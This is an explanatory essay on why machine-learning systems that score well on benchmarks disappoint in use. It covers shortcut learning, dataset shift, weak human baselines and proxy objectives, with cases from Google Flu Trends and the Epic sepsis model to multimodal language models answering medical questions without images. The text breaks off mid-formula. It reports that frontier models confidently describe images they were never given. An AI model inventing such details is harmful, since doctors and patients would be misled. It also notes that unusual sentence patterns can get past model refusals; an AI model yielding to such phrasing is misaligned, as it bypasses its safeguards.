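# What benchmark-to-deployment failures before large language models do and do not predict about language models

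## Benchmarks, deployment and the earlier failures

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Deployment is the use of a system by people who need its output for something other than testing. Before large language models came into wide use around 2022, many systems did well on benchmarks but disappointed in deployment. Google's flu tracker closely matched official figures in its test weeks, but some years later it greatly overestimated the peak of an epidemic. Netflix paid a million dollars for a rating predictor and never deployed the winning version. Microsoft announced that its speech recogniser was as good as professional transcribers, but within months IBM had found transcribers who made fewer errors.

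People now cite old cases of this kind in arguments about language models. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that developers train to predict text on a very broad corpus and then train further to follow instructions. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) analyse 28 cases in which good scores did not bring real-world usefulness, including chatbots and coding assistants as well as a hospital sepsis alarm and a risk score for criminal courts. An inference from the older systems to the newer ones is only as sound as the explanation of why the older ones failed. Five explanations recur: shortcut learning, dataset shift, weak human baselines, workflow misfit and proxy objectives. They apply at different points between a score and a benefit, so it helps to begin with where the score came from.

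### How developers built and tested a system before language models

Most of the earlier systems were trained by supervised learning, in which a developer shows a program many inputs with the right answers until it can produce the answers itself. The developer picked one task, collected one dataset of labelled examples for it, and split the dataset at random. The developer then trained the program on the larger part and scored it on the rest, called the held-out test set.

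Reading comprehension shows the pattern well. *SQuAD* (the Stanford Question Answering Dataset; Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains more than 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about passages from Wikipedia articles. The answer to each question is a stretch of text in the passage, and a SQuAD system only picks out such a stretch. The usual score, F1, measures how much the system's answer overlaps with the reference answer. It equals 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*), where precision *p* is the share of the system's words that occur in the reference and recall *r* is the share of the reference's words that the system found. A system that returns "Broncos" where the reference has "Denver Broncos" gets *p* = 1, *r* = 1/2 and an F1 of about 0.67.

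The random split gives the number its meaning. As Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, explain, it makes the training and test examples draws from the same distribution. Call that distribution *P*, the program *f* and the scoring rule *s*. The test score

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

then estimates the average score of *f* on fresh examples from *P*, and it usually does so very well. For a system with 90% accuracy on 10,000 test items, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points. So a lucky draw of test items is a poor explanation for most of the later disappointments. The trouble is that people in deployment bring examples from some other distribution, *Q*, and nothing in the calculation concerns *Q*.

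### What language models changed

Language models are developed differently. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text, using unlabeled text of every kind and with no single task in mind. Further training on instructions teaches it to respond to requests. Testers give it benchmarks only after this training. They use dozens of tests, including reading tests and law exams, and usually type in the questions much as a user would. The company releases the same model to the public as a general assistant, and users decide what to use it for.

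An earlier system that was trained on one half of a dataset could score well on the other half by exploiting quirks that both halves shared. A language model that wasn't trained on such a dataset has less opportunity to do this. But a training corpus that includes much of the web may contain the test questions themselves, which is called contamination. Developers also train their models on exercises that resemble popular tests, so whether a model was built for a given test is a matter of degree.

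The deployment distribution, *Q*, has changed as well. The flu tracker had a definite *Q*, the coming weeks, so anyone could wait and check its accuracy. Each user of a general assistant brings a different distribution of requests, and no test set is a random sample of what they will ask.

### From score to benefit

Suppose an insurer buys a program that answers questions about documents. The insurer is paying for customers to get correct answers sooner, but the benchmark measured only the program's score, which was high. For that score to lead to faster correct answers, the program has to have the underlying ability, such as finding the sentence that settles a question. It also has to work on the insurer's own policies, including bad scans, and the clerks have to consult it.

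The five mechanisms break the chain at different links:

- Shortcut learning breaks the link from score to ability. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the benchmark but relies on a cue that need not hold elsewhere, such as always choosing the date nearest to a key word in the question.
- A weak human baseline damages the same link by distorting how people read the score. The baseline is the measured human performance with which they compare the system. If the humans were hurried, "better than humans" overstates the ability even where the system's own score is sound.
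- Dataset shift, a difference between *P* and *Q*, breaks the link from ability to working system. The program can do the task on the data its developers had and does it worse on the insurer's.
- Workflow misfit breaks the link from working system to use. The output is accurate and does not suit the people, time, equipment or duties around it.
- A proxy objective breaks the link from use to outcome. Developers optimise or score something measurable in place of what people want, and the system duly improves the measurable thing.

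The categories in this list are not fully separate. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that succeeds on test data from the training distribution and fails on data from outside it, so a distribution shift is normally what reveals a shortcut. But a shift can also hurt a program that took no shortcut. A proxy objective can also cause a failure before deployment, when an organisation notices the gap between the proxy and the real outcome and never deploys the system.

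### Five episodes

Geirhos and colleagues cite face recognition as a field where networks are accurate overall but have high error rates on faces from minority groups. Overall accuracy can hide these errors. Suppose a program decides whether two photographs show the same person, a task called face verification, and one group supplies 5% of the test pairs. If the program errs on 20% of that group's pairs and 1% of the rest, its overall accuracy is still about 98%. At an airport where the same group supplies half of the travellers, the program would err more than one time in ten. This is an example of dataset shift, because the mix of faces has changed while the program has stayed the same.

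The weak point of SQuAD was its human baseline. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) puts human performance at an F1 of 91.22 and reports that systems passed it in September 2018, 25 months after the best score was 67.75. The human figure depended heavily on who measured it and how. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival dataset, puts it at 80.7 using a different method. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) explains that in the official procedure, the researchers advised crowdworkers to answer five questions in two minutes, then scored one worker's answer against the others'. A worker who answered "Broncos" when others answered "Denver Broncos" could lose a third of the mark even though the answer was correct.

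The Netflix Prize offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in predicting how many stars a customer would give a film. A team won in 2009 with a blend of hundreds of models, but Netflix judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work, according to a statement quoted by FlowingData (2012). Two earlier algorithms did go into service after engineers adapted them from 100 million ratings to more than 5 billion, according to the fuller quotation in Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million*, so the popular claim that the prize produced nothing is wrong. The episode mainly illustrates a proxy objective. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) recall in *The Netflix Recommender System* that when the company posted DVDs, a star rating was the main sign that anybody had watched the disc. Once customers streamed, Netflix could see what they watched,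 and it found better ways to help them choose than a high predicted rating. The episode is also partly a case of workflow misfit, because of the work needed to fit the winning blend into a running service.

Switchboard is a collection of recorded telephone conversations between strangers. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, reported that Microsoft's system got 5.8% of the words wrong, against 5.9% for professional transcribers. At IBM, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, had other professionals transcribe the same test recordings, and the best of them got 5.1% wrong. Microsoft's 5.9% was therefore a weak human baseline. IBM's own system had an error rate of 5.5%, which was better than that baseline but worse than IBM's best transcriber. Systems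 could also have used a shortcut, because 36 of the 40 test speakers also occur in the training data, and Saon and colleagues remark that their models are very good at memorising speech patterns from training.

Google Flu Trends used search queries to estimate the share of US doctor visits that involved influenza-like illness, one to two weeks before the official report of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, tested 50 million queries one at a time, kept 45, and obtained a mean correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures over 42 held-out weeks. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, found that in live use the original model missed the first wave of the 2009 pandemic, and the revised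 model put the peak of the 2012/13 season at 10.6% of visits when the CDC's figure was 6.1%. They suspect that the causes were changes in how people searched and differences between the epidemics, both of which are forms of dataset shift. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned that worry among healthy people could inflate the estimates.

The scoring rule also played a part. Correlation measures how closely estimates rise and fall with the true values, so estimates can score well even when they are consistently too high or too low. Even in the season of the large overshoot, the revised model's estimates accounted for 90% of the week-to-week variation in the CDC's figures.

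### Three outcomes that people call failure

"It failed in practice" can mean that the system gave wrong outputs on the data it met, that it worked but people did not use it, or that people used it but the outcome they cared about did not improve. Each failure calls for different evidence (accuracy in use, records of adoption, and a comparison of results with and without the system, respectively). A more accurate model directly fixes only the first.

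Google Flu Trends, the usual example of a system that did not work, was a poor replacement for official surveillance but a good addition to it, which is how Ginsberg and colleagues had presented it. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, point out that health officials had only partial CDC figures in real time, so those are the fair comparison. Flu Trends still did worse, with about 2.5 times the mean squared error of the partial figures, even leaving out the 2012/13 season, when it did very badly. But a simple correction using recent CDC data cut its error by 44% and brought it below that of the partial figures. Google closed the service in 2015 without giving reasons.

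The winning Netflix blend is an example of the second kind, a system that worked but wasn't used. As an example of the third, Mondal and Bhardwaj cite educational software that helps students finish an exercise but often doesn't help them remember or apply the material. Some past medical systems are purer examples of the second and third kinds than any of the five episodes.

SQuAD and Switchboard fit none of the three. In both, a claim about human-level performance failed, and the papers did not follow a product into use, so at least two of the five famous episodes were not observed deployment failures. Speech recognition can do badly in use. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, a review, cites median word error rates of 50% for Black patients and 33% for White patients when researchers ran a commercial Amazon service on speech from home healthcare. But that was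 a different system on different recordings, so it does not show how Microsoft's system performed after its Switchboard result.

A count of past failures is therefore a weak basis for predicting anything about language models. It is more useful to ask what condition produced each mechanism of failure and whether that condition holds for language models. Flu Trends went wrong because a fixed rule, fitted to a few years of searches, was applied to an outbreak and a public that behaved differently. Netflix had a convenient number to optimise when it could not see what people watched. Such conditions may hold for all, some or no uses of a language model. When a hospital tunes a general model on its own labelled records to do one job, it is again working with one task, one dataset and one score, and most of the old conditions return.

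## Models that learn shortcuts instead of the task

A program can give right answers for a reason its developers never intended. Geirhos and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, even though rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. The paint's colour and smell had always varied together, so success in the maze was not evidence of colour vision.

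### Why a held-out test misses a shortcut

A machine learning model can learn a shortcut, a decision rule that works on both the training examples and the held-out test examples. Ordinary testing therefore misses shortcuts, though it catches overfitted rules, which fail on the held-out examples.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on held-out pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned where each shape appeared. Nothing in the training data favoured shape over position, or over the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and scores on pictures with that layout could not have shown which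 of these rules the network was using.

Real cues are seldom perfect, but a program will still rely on one if it predicts the label more accurately than the intended rule does. Suppose an insurer trains a program to sort incoming letters into complaints and enquiries, half of each. In the letters it collected, most complaints had come through a web form that adds a reference number, and most enquiries had come by post. The presence or absence of a reference number predicts the correct label for 95% of the letters. Working out what the writer wants, which is the intended rule, gives the correct label for only 85%, because some letters are muddled and the program reads imperfectly. Training adjusts the program to reduce its errors, so it ends up relying on the reference number. The insurer chose the held-out letters at random, so the cue is also right for 95% of them, and the program scores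 95%.

Then the insurer moves all its correspondence to the web form. Every letter now has a reference number, so the cue matches the label half the time and accuracy falls to 50%, the same as chance. The intended rule would still be right in 85% of cases, so the shortcut is now 35 points less accurate, after being 10 points more accurate on the test.

A program that had learned both rules would have done no better. If the two rules make their errors independently, only the number is right in 0.95 × 0.15, or about 14%, of the original letters, and only the reading is right in 0.05 × 0.85, or about 4%. When the two disagree, the number is right more than three times as often as the reading, so training would give the reading no influence on the decision.

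A larger held-out set would only measure the 95% accuracy more precisely. The set does contain some evidence of the problem, because the program fails on every letter where the cue is wrong, which is one in twenty. But the average hides those letters, and somebody has to suspect the reference number before they can pick them out. More training data from the same source doesn't help much either. Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large datasets usually contain shortcuts, and that a common training method encourages networks to stop learning once they have found one simple predictor.

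### Two cases from before ChatGPT

In 2018 Zech and colleagues examined a network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays. As Geirhos and colleagues summarise the case, it did well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network could identify a scan's hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token visible on the image. Some hospitals had much more pneumonia than others, so knowing the hospital was enough for a reasonably good prediction.

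Suppose two hospitals supply 1,000 scans each, and 300 scans from the first show pneumonia but only 20 from the second. A rule that flags every scan from the first hospital catches 300 of the 320 cases without using any information about the lungs. It also raises 700 false alarms, but a network that combines this rule with a little real skill at detecting pneumonia can score well. At a third hospital, the rule can't help the network tell which scans show pneumonia. Pooling the two hospitals' data created this shortcut, although pooling is normally a sensible way to broaden a dataset.

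The other case comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. The task should require reading the premise. Gururangan and colleagues showed in 2018 that a classifier that saw only the hypothesis still did far better than the one in three expected from guessing. Crowdworkers had written the hypotheses after reading a premise, and a quick way to contradict "A man is playing a guitar" is to write "Nobody is playing". The classifier could therefore use words like "nobody" to predict the label. Researchers now call such a test a hypothesis-only baseline. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the same kind of check generally, and mention a model that answered questions about a film without being shown it.

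In 2019, McCoy and colleagues looked for a cue that involved both sentences. In the usual training data, a hypothesis made entirely of words from the premise generally follows from it. They wrote a test set, HANS, in which this is true only half the time. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" uses the same words as "The lawyer thanked the judge" but doesn't follow from it. Models with good scores on the standard test tended to answer that such sentences did follow. HANS exposed the shortcut because it has many items on which the cue gives the wrong answer, while a random sample of the original data would have few.

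Broad training was already in use by then, and it didn't prevent models from learning shortcuts. BERT, an early language model from Google, learned from a large amount of unlabelled text before developers tuned it on a particular task. On a dataset of arguments, it did better than chance by using cues such as the word "not", and Geirhos and colleagues report that its performance fell to chance when researchers removed such cues. But developers had tuned BERT on that dataset, and tuning is when a model learns a dataset's quirks. Today's general models are usually tested without such tuning, so one might hope that they don't rely on these shortcuts.

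### Medical questions without the picture

A modern version of the hypothesis-only test uses medical exam questions that come with an image. Researchers removed the images and gave the questions to several of the leading models of 2025 that accept both images and text. On 743 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 80.9% correctly with the image and 67.6% without it. That gap is hard to interpret because a written case history can be enough for a diagnosis, so the researchers hand-picked 175 questions whose answers depend on the image. Each has five options, so random guessing would get about 20% right.

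The table gives the percentage of correct answers on those 175 questions. For the last two columns, the researchers replaced all four wrong options with other plausible ones.

| Model | With image | Without image | Without image, options reordered | Without image, new wrong options | With image, new wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3 | 37.7 | 32.0 | 20.0 | 90.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4 | 37.1 | 33.1 | 17.1 | 92.6 |
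| o3 | 61.7 | 37.7 | 31.4 | 20.0 | 89.1 |
| o4-mini | 58.9 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 17.1 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4o | 46.3 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 84.0 |

GPT-5 scored 37.7% without the image. Random guessing would average 20% and, on 175 questions, would seldom score above about 26%, so GPT-5's result needs another explanation. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 3.4% because it often declined to answer when the image was missing, which is sensible but counts as an error under the scoring rule.

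A habit of favouring certain positions in the list of options explains few of the extra marks earned without the picture. When the options were reordered, GPT-5 got ten fewer questions right, at most about a third of its excess over guessing, and o4-mini's score did not fall. New wrong options had a much bigger effect, lowering GPT-5's score to exactly 20%. Its success without the picture therefore depended on how the right answer compared with the particular wrong answers the question-writers had chosen.

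With the image, the same change raised GPT-5's score to 90.9%. The new options were evidently easy to rule out using the image, and GPT-5 must have done so, since the text alone no longer helped.

The researchers also replaced the picture in each question with one that supported a different option, which became the right answer, and left the words unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. A model that ignored pictures would have kept giving its old answers and scored close to zero on the questions it used to get right, so GPT-5's 51.7% is further evidence that it uses the image much of the time. But a model that relied on the image properly should have lost little accuracy. The drop may slightly exaggerate the problem. GPT-5 did much better on these questions before the swap than on the 175, and if the researchers chose the swapped questions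 partly because models got them right, accuracy would have fallen somewhat with any new picture.

The models' written explanations are not much help in detecting shortcuts. The researchers read them and found correct answers justified by features that were not in the image. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer lowered accuracy on the journal's questions for every model except o4-mini.

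Results for somewhat newer models are uneven. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* tested four models on 327 image-based questions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 85.3% with images and 74.3% without. GPT-5.1, released the same month, did not improve with the images. A question that comes with an image may be answerable without it, so much of the 74.3% may reflect legitimate diagnosis from the text.

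Tangermann's *Frontier AI Models Are Doing Something Absolutely Bizarre* describes a Stanford study that had not yet been peer-reviewed. The team asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 questions about images it had not supplied, and all three confidently described visual details. The team's own model also took first place on a standard chest X-ray benchmark without access to any images. Mohammad Asadi, a co-author, told Tangermann that a model can combine patterns in the questions and the dataset with general statistics about how common each condition is.

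A model took first place on the chest X-ray benchmark without seeing the images, which shows that the benchmark is a bad test of reading X-rays. Testing whether a model can read them requires questions whose answers depend on the image. On such questions, the models of 2025 scored much better than chance but much worse than their headline scores. This evidence is not enough to support Marcus's conclusion from the Stanford paper, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, that jobs requiring visual understanding, such as architecture, are probably safe until somebody develops entirely new techniques.

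### Sentence patterns and invented languages

Shortcuts can also come from the form of a sentence. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies whether models associate a grammatical pattern with a topic. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb. If questions about geography often have this pattern, a model could learn to answer with a country whenever the pattern appears. One model answered "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of word classes.

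To study the effect under control, Shaib and colleagues tuned OLMo-2, a family of models with openly available training data, on 21,606 statements of fact, such as which country a place belongs to or what genre a work has. They gave each kind of fact a sentence pattern of its own, and then checked how well the models completed facts in various wordings. These are the results for the largest of the three models:

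- With the usual pattern for that kind of fact, it was right 94% of the time.
- With a pattern borrowed from another kind of fact, it was right 40% of the time.
- With the usual pattern but key words replaced by their opposites, it was still right 93% of the time, although the sentence no longer meant the same thing.
- With random words of the right classes in the usual pattern, it was right 13% of the time.

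The nonsense question about Paris is therefore an extreme example. Grammar alone rarely produced the right answer, but in a fluent sentence it could outweigh the meaning of the words. Size helped only with paraphrased statements, which the largest model got right 84% of the time and the smallest 53%. The two models did about equally badly with borrowed patterns.

The researchers had put this correlation into the training data on purpose, so these numbers are evidence that a broadly trained model can still pick up a shortcut during tuning, but they don't measure how often the shortcut occurs in ordinary models. Shaib and colleagues also tested models without adding their own training, and the results varied widely. In one version of the test, which replaced key words with synonyms, the OLMo-2 model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) fell from 85% to 48% on judging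 the mood of tweets when its instructions came in a pattern from another task. Meta's Llama-4-Maverick fell only from 84% to 81% on an inference task. Shaib and colleagues also found signs of the shortcut in GPT-4o and showed that unusual sentence patterns can sometimes get past a model's refusals.

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested the sceptical claim that language models have only surface patterns to go on. They described invented languages whose rules go against the habits of ordinary text, and asked models to write in them or translate into them. They gave no examples, so a model that only continued familiar word sequences would tend to get the answer wrong. For every rule, they collected 50 outputs each from GPT-4o, OLMo, Qwen with and without its "thinking" mode, and a Llama model trained only to predict text.

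Each rule in the initial results was clearly followed by at least one model, and most rules were followed by most models. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. Performance varied widely between models, and the researchers found that a strong bias towards ordinary-looking text remained. They claim only that surface statistics cannot be the whole explanation, and explicitly say they have not shown human-like understanding. Their claim seems right to me only if one accepts their measure of "surface", but exact translations into a language no one has ever written are hard to explain by surface statistics alone.

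The two sets of experiments are compatible because a model can have an ability and still not use it when an easier cue leads to the same answer. Zimmerman and colleagues removed the shortcut, so a model could succeed only by using the instruction, and models often could. Shaib and colleagues left the sentence pattern available alongside the meaning, and the tuned models relied on the pattern. Most benchmark questions can be answered using either the ability or the cue, so a correct answer does not show which one the model used.

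### Prior knowledge, memory and progress

Answering a medical question without its image is sometimes legitimate, since doctors also use a patient's age and history and their knowledge of which diseases are common. For the medical stress tests, three clinicians rated each benchmark and agreed closely on whether its questions could be answered without the image (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). They judged the questions from *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, to be mostly answerable from the text. GPT-5 scored 86.6% on these questions with images and 82.9% without, and given the clinicians' judgment, the second score is no reason to fault the model.

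A fair way to judge whether a cue is a shortcut is to check whether it will be available in deployment. In a clinic, a model will have the patient's history but not a list of options that includes four wrong diagnoses. By that standard, the 37.7% on the 175 questions is suspect, though perhaps not all of it. The new wrong options were plausible, and if they fit the case history as well as the right answer did, accuracy would have fallen to chance even with sound reasoning from the history.

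Geirhos and colleagues propose a stricter rule, adapted from animal psychology, against crediting a system with a high-level ability if a shortcut adequately explains the result. Applying this rule can also count in a model's favour. With the new options, GPT-5 scored 20% from the text alone, so no shortcut in the text adequately explains its 90.9% score with the picture.

A model could also answer correctly without the picture if it had memorized the question and its answer from training. This contamination is a different fault from learning a shortcut, because the model needs no rule. Replacing the wrong options left the question and the right answer unchanged, so a model that had simply memorized the answer should have kept its score, but GPT-5 fell to the level of guessing. Unless its memory depended on seeing the original set of options, memorization explains little of the 37.7%.

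Newer models also do better on the altered tests, which counts against the idea that progress is only better guessing. With the image present and the options reordered, GPT-4o scored 46.9% and GPT-5 scored 70.9%. But GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o shrank from 47 points on the original pictures to 10 on the replacements, so the ordinary score greatly overstated a real gain on those questions.

The evidence for the models of 2026 is less direct. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes RadLE 2.0, a hard radiology test that compared 16 models with radiologists on 200 cases. Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists on plain accuracy. On the main measure, which deducts points for confident errors, the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The test measures diagnosis and knowing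 when to abstain, but it does not separate use of the image from clever guessing, so it cannot show whether newer models rely on shortcuts less.

A test designed to block shortcuts blocks only the ones its designers thought of. Geirhos and colleagues cite the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of common-sense questions about language. When language models began to do suspiciously well on it, researchers re-examined the test and found more shortcuts than the designers had expected.

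### What broad training removes

Broad training removes the quirks of a single dataset, such as contradictions that contain "nobody" or pneumonia cases that come mostly from one hospital. Tuning the model on a narrow dataset, as Shaib and colleagues did, reintroduces such quirks.

Training on many sources does not remove cues that those sources share. Exam writers everywhere struggle to invent wrong answers that look right, and a model trained on much of the web has read a great many exams. It may have learned a general skill at spotting the odd option out, which it can apply to a new test. This shortcut is harder to detect than reliance on a metal token in an X-ray. Researchers could often expose an older system's shortcut by trying a second dataset that lacked the quirk, but a second multiple-choice exam may well contain the same cues as the first.

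Shortcuts are also likely to have different consequences when language models are deployed. The pneumonia detector did badly at new hospitals because it had learned little else to fall back on. A general model that can no longer rely on the answer options still has its other abilities, and GPT-5 made considerable, if unreliable, use of images. The earlier cases are therefore a good reason to expect inflated scores from language models, but a weaker reason to expect the models to fail badly in use.

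The models' tendency to describe missing images is more worrying because it can do harm outside a test. If a scan fails to upload, a doctor or patient needs to know that there is no scan. GPT-4o lost marks on the 175 questions because it often declined to answer, but the models that scored higher without the picture would be more likely to return a plausible report when the scan is missing.

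## Differences between test data and the data met in use

A program can learn exactly the task its developers intended and still do badly when the data change. Suppose it learned to find pneumonia on adults' X-rays by examining the lungs, as a radiologist would. It may make many more mistakes on small children, whose chests have different proportions. Dataset shift alone would cause these mistakes, since the program never relied on a cue like the metal token that Zech and colleagues found.

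### Three forms of shift

*Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) defines dataset shift as a difference between the joint distribution of inputs and labels in the training data and in the data to which people apply the model. A joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of an input *x* and a label *y*. It splits into factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

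*Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) distinguishes three forms of shift by the factor that changes:

- In covariate shift, the inputs change, *P*(*x*), but the right answer for any given input stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then meets cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat.
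- In label shift, the frequency of the labels changes, *P*(*y*). A disease becomes rarer, for example, while the patients who have it look the same as before.
- In concept shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes, *P*(*y*|*x*). The same question about a tax allowance has a different right answer after the law changes. Google Flu Trends met something similar when healthy people began to search for flu out of worry.

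Some of these changes are much easier to notice than others, because people who use a model can usually see the new inputs but not the right answers. A hospital can tell from its records that its patients have got older, but it won't discover that a symptom now points to a different illness until somebody checks the diagnoses.

### How the frequency of a disease changes the value of an alarm

Label shift can make a program much less useful without changing its accuracy. Suppose a program raises an alarm for 90% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and raises no alarm for 90% of healthy ones (its specificity). Its developers test it in a specialist clinic where 300 of every 1,000 patients are ill. For every 1,000 patients, it raises 270 true alarms and 70 false ones, so about 79% of its alarms are true.

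A general hospital then buys the program, and there only 20 of every 1,000 patients are ill. The program raises 18 true alarms and 98 false ones, so about 16% of its alarms are true. It is still right about 90% of the patients. If π is the share of patients who are ill, the share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\pi)}$$

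This formula doesn't depend on how the program learned, so it also applies to a language model that screens insurance claims for fraud. A better model can have higher sensitivity and specificity, but whoever installs it still needs to know how common fraud is among the claims it will read.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to many US hospitals, built a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. It developed the first version using data from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

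In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, and the model missed 1,709 of these (67%) at an alert threshold of 6. The alerts identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

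The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18%. Mondal and Bhardwaj describe this as "incorrectly alerting on 18% of patients", but the figure includes 843 hospitalisations in which the patient did have sepsis. The other 6,128 had false alarms, which is about 16% of all hospitalisations and 88% of those with an alert.

Wong and colleagues also measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63 at Michigan.

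Different patients explain only part of that fall. Karandeep Singh, a co-author, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. Another hospital, which relied on diagnosis codes as Epic had, measured an AUROC of 0.834 for the same model.

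The choice of sepsis definition alone can change a model's measured performance. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 of Epic's model silently on 198,494 encounters at a Massachusetts hospital group. For the same patients and the same scores, the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they used.

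The original model may have had a shortcut too, because it used antibiotics as an input. If a clinician's order marks the onset of sepsis, a model that takes such orders as input may partly be detecting what the clinician already suspects. So the case people most often cite for dataset shift also involves a changed label and possibly a shortcut.

Other sources give better evidence that the patients mattered. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 encounters. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Very ill patients without sepsis can resemble patients who have it, so the inputs changed along with the frequency of the disease. The alarm formula on its own would miss this and suggest that alerts become more reliable where sepsis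 is common, because it holds sensitivity and specificity fixed. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that the original model caught 14.7% of cases in two county emergency departments.

A visible change in inputs does not prove that accuracy has fallen. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%, and total alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. But hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and the researchers did not check whether the alerts were correct.

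Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 and let hospitals tune it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested tuned copies on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. For comparison, the study set each system's threshold at the score that caught 60% of its sepsis cases.

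| Health system | Sepsis rate in the analysis | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site, so tuning on local data and the redesign together clearly helped, though the study doesn't show how much each contributed. The sites still differed so much that Michigan would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases if it had copied Emory's threshold of 37. The speed of a hospital's laboratory also affected the model, because version 2 needs a blood count to give reliable scores in the first hour. The analysis left out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases because they met the definition before a blood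 count was available.

### A second test set for ImageNet

The hospitals differed in so many ways that it is hard to tell what a small shift does by itself. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) came close to isolating one. ImageNet is a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, and researchers had competed on the same test photographs for almost ten years. Recht and colleagues repeated the original procedure to build a new test set of 10,000 photographs. They took images from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid online workers the same instructions for choosing correct examples.

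Every model did worse on the new photographs, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model on the old test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a famous early network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Recht and colleagues split the increase in error into three parts. If *S* and *S′* are the old and new test sets, *D* and *D′* are the distributions behind them, and *L* is a model's error rate, then

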